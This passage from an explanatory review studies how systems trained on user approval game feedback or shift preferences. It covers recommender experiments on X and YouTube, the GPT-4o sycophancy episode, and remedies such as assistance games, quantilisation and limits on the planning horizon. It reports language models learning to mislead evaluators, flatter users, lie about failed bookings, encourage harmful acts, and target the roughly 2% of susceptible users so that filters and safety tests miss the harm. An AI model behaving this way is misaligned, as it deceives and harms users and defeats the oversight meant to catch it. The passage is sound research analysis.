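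Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostile content were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of change in American attitudes. However, both intervals nearly reach zero, and the experiment did not test whether the changes lasted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while using the feed, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

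To link this to Russell's claim, we need to know whether hostility increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that maximised engagement might therefore show more political posts, and so more hostile ones, even if the hostility itself added no engagement. The experiment can't rule out a modest increase. Participants who saw more hostile posts shared 1.07% of the posts they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A week is also too short to show whether a more hostile user becomes more valuable to the company later.

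In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to either X's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The sample was 4,965 people, according to Nature Asia. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

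*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching on the algorithm increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification did not detectably change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities.

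Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets, and led them to follow conservative activists. People kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts. This may help to explain why earlier experiments that replaced Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes, since those algorithms may already have had their effect before researchers switched them off.

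The results from YouTube and X are compatible, because a feed that people use for seven weeks can change whom they follow, while half an hour on an unfamiliar website cannot. The type of content probably matters too, since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after only a week by targeting hostile posts. The experiments on X are good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions and feelings, by a few points in each case.

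### Have deployed systems learned to change people?

None of these experiments shows that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because changed users would be more profitable. Engagement rose on X's algorithmic feed, but it would also rise if the algorithm showed each person the post they were most likely to click next. The conservative tilt could reflect what users click on or how the company designed its ranking. In either case, opinions would move as a side effect, as they did under the short-sighted recommender in Carroll's simulation.

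The experiments also don't test Russell's claim about predictability. They report changes in opinions, feelings, viewing and the accounts people follow. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether a user's clicks became easier to predict after weeks on the feed than those of a similar user on a chronological feed. They would also have to check whether this happened because her preferences changed or because the system had more data about her.

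A recommender system's incentive to change its users' preferences depends on how the company trains it. Ranking posts by the chance of an immediate click creates no such incentive. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* describes a growing trend towards training for long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta, and this does create an incentive to change users if the system can. Testing can create a similar pressure. If a company compares, over six months, several versions trained for short-term engagement and keeps the one with the most active users, it may select a version that changed its users, even though none was trained to do so.

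A recommender that had learned to change people would probably sometimes give up clicks now for more clicks later, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. A company could check for this by finding recommendations that its system predicted would do badly at first and seeing whether higher engagement followed. It would have to exclude cases in which the system was only testing what a user liked, because that also reduces clicks at first.

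Changes in the mix of users could produce a misleading result. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Krueger and colleagues' earlier point that a recommender can also improve its results by attracting more people who are easy to please. If moderates leave a service and partisans stay, its average user becomes more extreme although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers would therefore have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave. The experiments on X used a browser extension to record what the feed displayed and how people responded, but it could not record how much future engagement the system predicted from each post, which only the company could disclose.

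## Evidence from language models trained on human feedback

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a company's recommender, but they can train a language model themselves and read all of its output. This lets them test directly whether a system trained on people's approval learns to get approval for output that doesn't deserve it. The best evidence on whether such a system also changes what people want comes from trials that followed people for several weeks.

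### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so their experiments could not test whether models learn to deceive people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

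The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In a pilot study of the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The verdicts from this rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

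Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
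|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the share of correct answers in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

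The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

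Training the models changed what evaluators believed about particular answers, and so changed their reports. There was no sign that it changed what they wanted, which was to find the right answer and collect the bonus. They would presumably have withdrawn their approval if they had seen the answer key, just as Nadia would after hearing the recordings of her guitar playing. This is feedback gaming, and errors in the proxy explain it well. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

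The models had only about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Evaluators with an hour would surely have caught more mistakes. But people who rate chatbots on public websites often spend about a minute on an answer, so the time limits may have been generous by comparison.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity could identify flawed code. It did little better than guessing on their model, which nobody had trained to mislead. In earlier research, a similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger.

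### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Wen and colleagues kept the source of the reward fixed while the model trained. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a company would be doing if it repeatedly trained a chatbot on its own users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, adjusted the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process with the new version.

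The experiments used four settings, divided into 28 narrower ones, with about 128,000 opening situations. In the therapy setting, a user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft and rates the chatbot highly if it supports giving in. The chatbot learned to encourage users to give in without mentioning the consequences. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

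In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The user tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all. Lang and colleagues' assistant, which hid an error message during an installation, had the same incentive, but here a model found the strategy through training.

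In the advice setting, a simulated user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to omit the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

These settings differ in whether and how the user changed. The booking user acquired a false belief and based her rating on it. The therapy and political users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing what they already wanted or believed, so training did not need to change their wants or beliefs. The advice user made a different decision, which raised her later ratings. This comes closest to the account based on control, because the chatbot got higher ratings by first changing the user's situation. However, she only decided to try a cigarette, which does not amount to a lasting taste for smoking.

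Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They chose the term "feedback gaming" over Everitt and Hutter's "feedback tampering", which they thought better suited to deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. They note that either term would fit the mathematics.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although new strategies could arise only from random sampling of replies. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Some of it spread between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only in the advice setting also learned to lie about bookings.

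### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, because most people who ask a therapist for help with a gambling problem do not want encouragement to gamble. Some users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user's character, which described the first group as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while treating almost everyone else properly.

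Some invented ratings show how targeting susceptible users can raise a chatbot's average rating. Suppose most users rate sound advice at 8 and encouragement at 2, while susceptible users rate sound advice at 5 and encouragement at 9. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.94 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement. It is highest, at 8.02, when only the susceptible users get encouragement. The gain is tiny, but a training process that rewards each good rating separately can still produce this behaviour. Encouraging a user gives the higher expected rating only if the chance that she is susceptible exceeds 60%, so the chatbot needs a reliable clue that she is.

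The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to harm users who liked red. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only as the conversation went on. It made more mistakes, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

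Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads fifty randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often didn't change even when every user in training was susceptible. With 2% susceptible users, the scores were no different from the original model's. These tests use general questions, which contain nothing like the clues that trigger the harmful replies.

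When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it also described a plan to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. This does not establish intention, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer. Training had rewarded only the advice, not the reasoning, so the justifications may have resulted from the behaviour.

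### Defences that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the chatbot scored better on the standard safety tests, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the added examples had worked.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter correctly removed the most blatant conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that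 remained.

Filtering failed most clearly in the booking setting. It stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still missed this tactic because a question about the weather looks harmless by itself. Extra checks had the same weakness against Armstrong's siren worlds.

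### What a simulated user can show

All these users were language models following instructions, some of which were unrealistic. Real booking tools do not always fail, and trying something harmful does not usually make people like a chatbot more. The study aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. The result with 2% of users makes the simulation easier to accept, since it requires only that a few real people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. These reports suggest a link, but a handful of cases without a comparison group cannot establish the cause.

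The experiments provide much less evidence about preference shift. The therapy and political conversations had only one reply, and those in the other two settings had two. Such short conversations give a chatbot little chance to gain reward from changing someone's tastes. In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories became worthwhile only over three or more steps. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. But the training was unstable, and they concluded that their method was too weak at optimising over several steps. This result is therefore poor evidence that longer planning horizons are safe. A better test would need a stable method and simulated users whose tastes could change in a known way, like those in the recommender simulations.

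### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed chatbot provides a real but less controlled case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

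OpenAI's explanation of the episode is more tentative than the common claim that it proves thumbs-up data made a chatbot sycophantic. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

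Before launching the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so the release decision shared a weakness with the training.

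Neither measure shows what happened to users. Some may have believed false praise, some may have enjoyed praise they did not believe, and some may have come to want more of it. OpenAI judged the update a mistake partly because its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Someone who thinks there is no fixed target could reply that the company chose its own standard over its users' ratings. The ratings alone did not justify that choice, but it was easy to defend here because few people would want a chatbot to urge them into impulsive actions.

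In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users come to regret flattery. But, like training a recommender for long-term engagement, it could also create an incentive to change what satisfies users.

### Whether assistants change what people want

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared eleven leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more often. It also reported two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies made participants less inclined to help others, yet participants rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it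 again. The experiments measured judgements and intentions after brief contact, so they do not show lasting changes in anyone's tastes.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations on personal topics chosen because the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Each week they said how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from people close to them.

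People in every group with a chatbot could still prefer their friends, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as an exploratory one, so it deserves less weight than their main results. Users of the sycophantic version spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

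The difference in advice-seeking looks like a preference shift, but it appeared early and then persisted, so people may instead have discovered in the first week that they liked this chatbot. The question asked before the trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because it was about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly questions were about the particular chatbot each person was using. Random assignment still shows that the sycophantic version caused the difference between the groups, but not how much each person changed from her starting point.

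In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who counted only the choices would see a clear preference for the sycophantic version but not the reasons for it.

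### A desire measured before and after

The strongest evidence of a changed preference comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from very cold to very warm. The warmer versions were more "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous, interested in the user and ready to claim feelings and experiences of their own. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

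Participants rated their desire for future AI companionship from 0 to 100 before and after the four weeks. After adjusting for the first rating, those who had used the warm versions ended 5.83 points higher than those who had used the cold ones (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Talking about personal matters instead of politics made a difference of 7.50 points. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their desire for AI companionship a month later.

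Greater enjoyment did not explain why people wanted more. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the final week, and was higher with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting their chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Four weeks with a warm version brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

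The change in desire may be partly due to a change in belief. Users of the warm versions were 4.93 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, although the researchers measured this only at the end. Someone who wants a companion because she thinks it has feelings might want it less if she stopped believing that. As with Bob, it would then be hard to say whether the chatbot had changed her preferences or only misled her about what would satisfy them.

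The trial has other limits. It compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so the 5.83 points could include a fall in desire among people who found the cold versions off-putting. The second measurement came at the end of the four weeks, so we don't know whether the desire lasted. People also don't always do what they say they intend to do. Still, the trial was randomised and measured the same desire twice, and it found that repeated use of warm chatbots left people wanting AI companionship more than repeated use of cold ones did.

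### From gaming feedback to changing preferences

The experiments that trained models on approval were separate from the trials that measured what people wanted. The table shows what each contributes.

| Source | How the behaviour arose | What changed in people | Same preference measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Training on stand-ins for human approval | Beliefs about answers, and so reports | No |
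| Williams and colleagues, booking | Training on simulated ratings | A simulated user's belief, and so her report | No |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | Training on simulated ratings | The simulated user's report | No |
| Williams and colleagues, advice | Training on simulated ratings | A simulated user's decision and later reports | No |
| OpenAI | Training partly on real users' ratings | Not measured beyond users' approval | No |
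| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Contact with sycophantic replies | Trust and intentions | No lasting preference measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructions from the researchers | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction | Not with the same question |
| Kirk and colleagues | Direct changes to the model's internal activity | Desire for AI companionship, belief in AI consciousness | Yes, for the desire |

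The evidence for feedback gaming is therefore good, since it includes real evaluators, several models and a deployed system whose maker suspects the same cause. The evidence that assistants can change what people want is newer and the effects are modest, but it no longer comes only from simulations. None of these studies shows a language model learning to change people's preferences because the change would earn it more reward later. Kirk and colleagues chose how warm each version of their model would be, and the model received no extra reward when a participant came to want more companionship.

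Preferences might shift even without such a model. In their trial, the moderately warm version was the most engaging and also produced the greatest desire for future companionship, while the warmest version put people off. A developer who adjusted warmth only to please users in the present could therefore choose the setting that most increases their desire for future companionship. The short-sighted recommender in Carroll's simulation also shifted its users' preferences without any incentive to do so.

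Repeated training could then strengthen the effect. People who have come to want a companion may give higher ratings to warm replies, and the next version will learn from those ratings. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility of such a cycle, and they found that people who felt sadder at parting from their chatbot also wanted more companionship in future. That is a correlation, and they did not retrain their model on participants' later ratings. To test the cycle, researchers would have to retrain a model on its users' ratings over several rounds and compare those users with people who kept using the original version. Approval ratings alone would not be enough, because they could rise either if the chatbot improved or if users became easier to please.

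## What each view recommends, and how well it works

Each view of the drift implies a remedy, and trying the remedy is one way to test the view. If errors in the proxy cause the drift, a system that allows for those errors should drift less. If influence over people or over the learning process causes it, a system that gains nothing from influence should drift less even with the same proxy. These tests are rarely conclusive, because a remedy can fail if its designers applied it badly, and one that succeeds may have acted on two causes at once.

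### Making the system uncertain about values

Someone who blames proxy errors can build a system that treats its proxy as possibly wrong. Stuart Russell and his colleagues developed this idea as the assistance game, in which a person and a machine work for the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine assigns a probability to each possible goal and treats what the person says and does as evidence of the goal. Her objections are useful because they suggest that a plan is worse than it looked.

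Suppose Nadia's video service is considering a new mix of recommendations. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the mix is worth 10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking her has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the service lets her veto the mix, and she vetoes it only when it is bad, the expected value is 6. If she judges wrongly with probability e, the expected value is 6 − 10e, which is still more than 2 if e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, the service does better to defer to her if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

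Inverse reward design applies similar caution to a reward function that designers wrote by hand. The machine treats the function as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, and as much weaker evidence about other situations. Suppose the designers used a count of clicks as the reward, tested it with lessons and concerts, and liked the results. Many goals would fit those tests, and they may assign different values to a format that nobody tested. If the new format is worth 20 under one of two equally likely goals and −4 under the other, its average of 8 beats a lesson worth 6 under both. A cautious service that compares the worst cases would still choose the lesson. This helps against extremal errors, but it would also keep Nadia from good formats that the designers never thought of.

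Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty protects people only while it lasts. He distinguishes the system's current estimate of its goal, U, from the formal target, T, which U is supposed to approach as the system learns. But if the designers defined T badly, learning does not bring T any closer to what people actually value, V.

In his example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it learns from how people behave, and it heeds a warning not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and concludes that the best action under the definition is to feed people heroin, because that is what their brains "maximally want". People shout at it to stop, but it already knows everything about brains that the definition requires, so the shouting gives it no new evidence. The definition was wrong from the start, but the mistake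 didn't matter while the AI knew little about brains.

The same thing can happen with Nadia's veto. Once the service is 99% sure that its plan is good, deferring to her is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a learner can become very confident of a wrong goal when it doesn't consider the right one. Suppose Nadia wants people to play music with, but the service considers only lessons and stunts, and starts with even odds. If each evening's clicks are twice as likely under the stunt goal as under the lesson goal, the odds after ten evenings are 1,024 to 1 in favour of stunts.

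Defenders of the approach can reply that a badly defined target is at least as dangerous in a system that was never uncertain. An uncertain system responds to feedback for a while, which gives people time to notice the mistake. Defenders can also argue that the heroin case depends on an odd definition of the target. If the target is what people value, and the AI has a sensible model of how people express their values, then a crowd shouting "stop" is strong evidence that they don't want heroin. Designers could include many rival accounts of how behaviour relates to values, so that no single brain scan would settle what people want.

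This reply has merit, but it relies on a sensible model of how people express their values. Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to find any flaw in that model, just as it would in a simpler proxy. Adding more uncertainty also causes problems. An AI that can never resolve its doubts cannot learn from protests, and one that is cautious enough to be safe everywhere may never act. Programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that look safe. The defenders' case is stronger for a system like Nadia's service, whose designers can still rewrite the target after a bad month, than for the superintelligence in the heroin example.

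Uncertainty about the reward helps less against preference shift, because the usual assistance game assumes that the person has a fixed reward the machine only has to discover. When Omar's service measured his satisfaction perfectly, no uncertainty remained, and changing his preferences still gave the highest total satisfaction.

### Searching less hard

Those who think that optimisation does harm only under certain conditions can keep the proxy and limit the search. Penalties for leaving a reference model do this, and so does quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human editor might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. This can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before, so

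expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from an ordinary action.

The bound holds for any kind of harm, and nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally ordinary plans for Nadia's next month. In 999 of them the service is honest. The true values of these plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the proxy ranks them correctly. In the remaining plan the service manipulates her. That plan is worth −100 but has the highest proxy score.

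| How the service chooses | Chance of the manipulative plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score | 100% | −100 |
| At random from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 10% | −1.0 |
| At random from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 1% | 8.4 |
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 |

Choosing from the top 100 gives a much better result than either extreme. But the best value of q depends on how rare the manipulative plans are and how much harm they do, and designers may not know either.

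The method fails to prevent manipulation if manipulation is common among ordinary plans. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 plans manipulate Nadia and all of them outscore the honest ones. A quantiliser that picks from the top 100 will then always manipulate her. The bound still holds, but it allows a tenfold increase on 10%, which is 100%, so it gives no protection. Even a quantiliser that picks from the top 500 will manipulate her 20% of the time, twice as often as a random choice would. Flattery by chatbots is probably a problem for quantilisers, as it is for reference-model penalties. Designers could remove flattery from the ordinary actions first, but they would have to recognise it, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tried missed borderline cases.

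Influence that builds up over many recommendations causes another problem. If the service picks from the top tenth separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten recommendations can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. Each recommendation may look ordinary even though no editor would have produced the whole sequence. To keep the original bound, the service has to rank and choose complete plans.

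### Changing how far ahead the system plans

If influence is the cause, designers can try to remove the incentive for it, starting with the planning horizon. Researchers have given conflicting advice about the horizon. Some recommend a short one, so that a system has no incentive to change people for the sake of later reward, while others point out that harmful influence can increase reward within a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

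A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty steps to persuade someone of a conspiracy theory, a system that trains on five-step episodes will never learn how. A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because the system has more time to recover the reward it gave up while changing the person. But it can also make the system account for drawbacks that a short-sighted system ignores, such as a user losing trust and no longer reading.

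Their theorem that enough steps make it worthwhile to change someone like Omar concerns the second effect. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s with a person whose preferences are θ. She starts in situation s₀ with preferences θ₀. One action, available in some situation that the system can reach, changes her preferences permanently to θ₁ and leaves her in situation s₁. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

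r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never changes her. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a growing gain. Changing the person takes a limited number of steps, and the system's loss during them doesn't depend on how long it runs afterwards. From then on, it gains more than ε per step on average, so over H steps it gains roughly εH, which eventually exceeds any fixed loss. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, actions with predictable results and a person who never changes back. It doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, or whether the change is bad for her.

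For Omar, we can calculate the length. Changing him uses one step that scores 0, after which each rant scores 9, while each documentary scores 6 without the change. Over H steps, changing him pays only if

9(H − 1) > 6H,

which means H > 3. At three steps the two plans tie at 18, and at four the service gets 27 by changing him and 24 by leaving him alone. If he came to value rants at only 7, it would take eight steps. A short horizon therefore gives good protection against influence that is only slightly profitable, but much less against influence that is very profitable.

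Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the reward at each later step by a discount factor γ, so that a reward two steps away counts for γ² of its value. Over unlimited steps, changing Omar is worth 9γ/(1 − γ) and leaving him alone is worth 6/(1 − γ). The service changes him if γ is above two-thirds, and designers commonly set γ above 0.9.

### When one step is already harmful

A horizon of one step does not remove every incentive to influence people, as the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues shows. In a version with invented numbers, a trusting reader scores clickbait at 10 and news at 8, but clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she then scores clickbait at 1 and news at 3. A service that considers only today's item gives the trusting reader clickbait. If it considers two days, clickbait followed by news earns 13, while news followed by clickbait earns 18, so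 it starts with news. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it will show news every day and never show the clickbait it planned for the next day.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues describe its test as a success. But they warn that a longer horizon could also let a service discover habits that take weeks to form, such as compulsive viewing. There is also no simple rule for choosing a safe horizon. In one of their constructed examples, influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

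It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. That prediction includes everything the viewer will watch afterwards, even though the system looks short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time. After each release, the company can use new sessions to improve its predictions, and the next version will choose the videos with the highest predicted session watch time. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. In Omar's case, such a service would learn to predict a high total after the step that changes him, and would choose that step.

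### How training can restore the incentive

The process that selects among learners may favour long-term results even if every learner is short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that could do better by changing the data they would later receive. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

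In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A short-sighted agent should still defect. Cooperating plays the same role as changing Omar, because the agent gives up reward now to be in a better position later.

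Ordinary short-sighted training nearly always led to defection. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Learners that had cooperated earlier scored better when the process compared them, so it copied them.

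The incentive could also appear without a population. A short-sighted Q-learning agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, even though defecting always gives a higher reward on the current step.

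They also simulated a news recommender that tried to predict which article each user would click. By design, seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. They compared ordinary training with population-based training on 20 recommenders at a time, judging them only by accuracy. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

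When accuracy was above 60%, population-based training caused more change in users than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below 60%, it caused less, so the recommenders seem to have needed some skill before they could benefit from the incentive. The researchers built the change into the simulation, so it cannot show how much real services change their users, but it does show that the choice of training method can increase the change while the measure of success stays the same.

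Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment. A learner that makes one group of users easier to predict soon moves to another group, so a competitor gets the benefit. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in the recommender simulation, which more closely resembles a real service.

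### Ignoring the reward from influence

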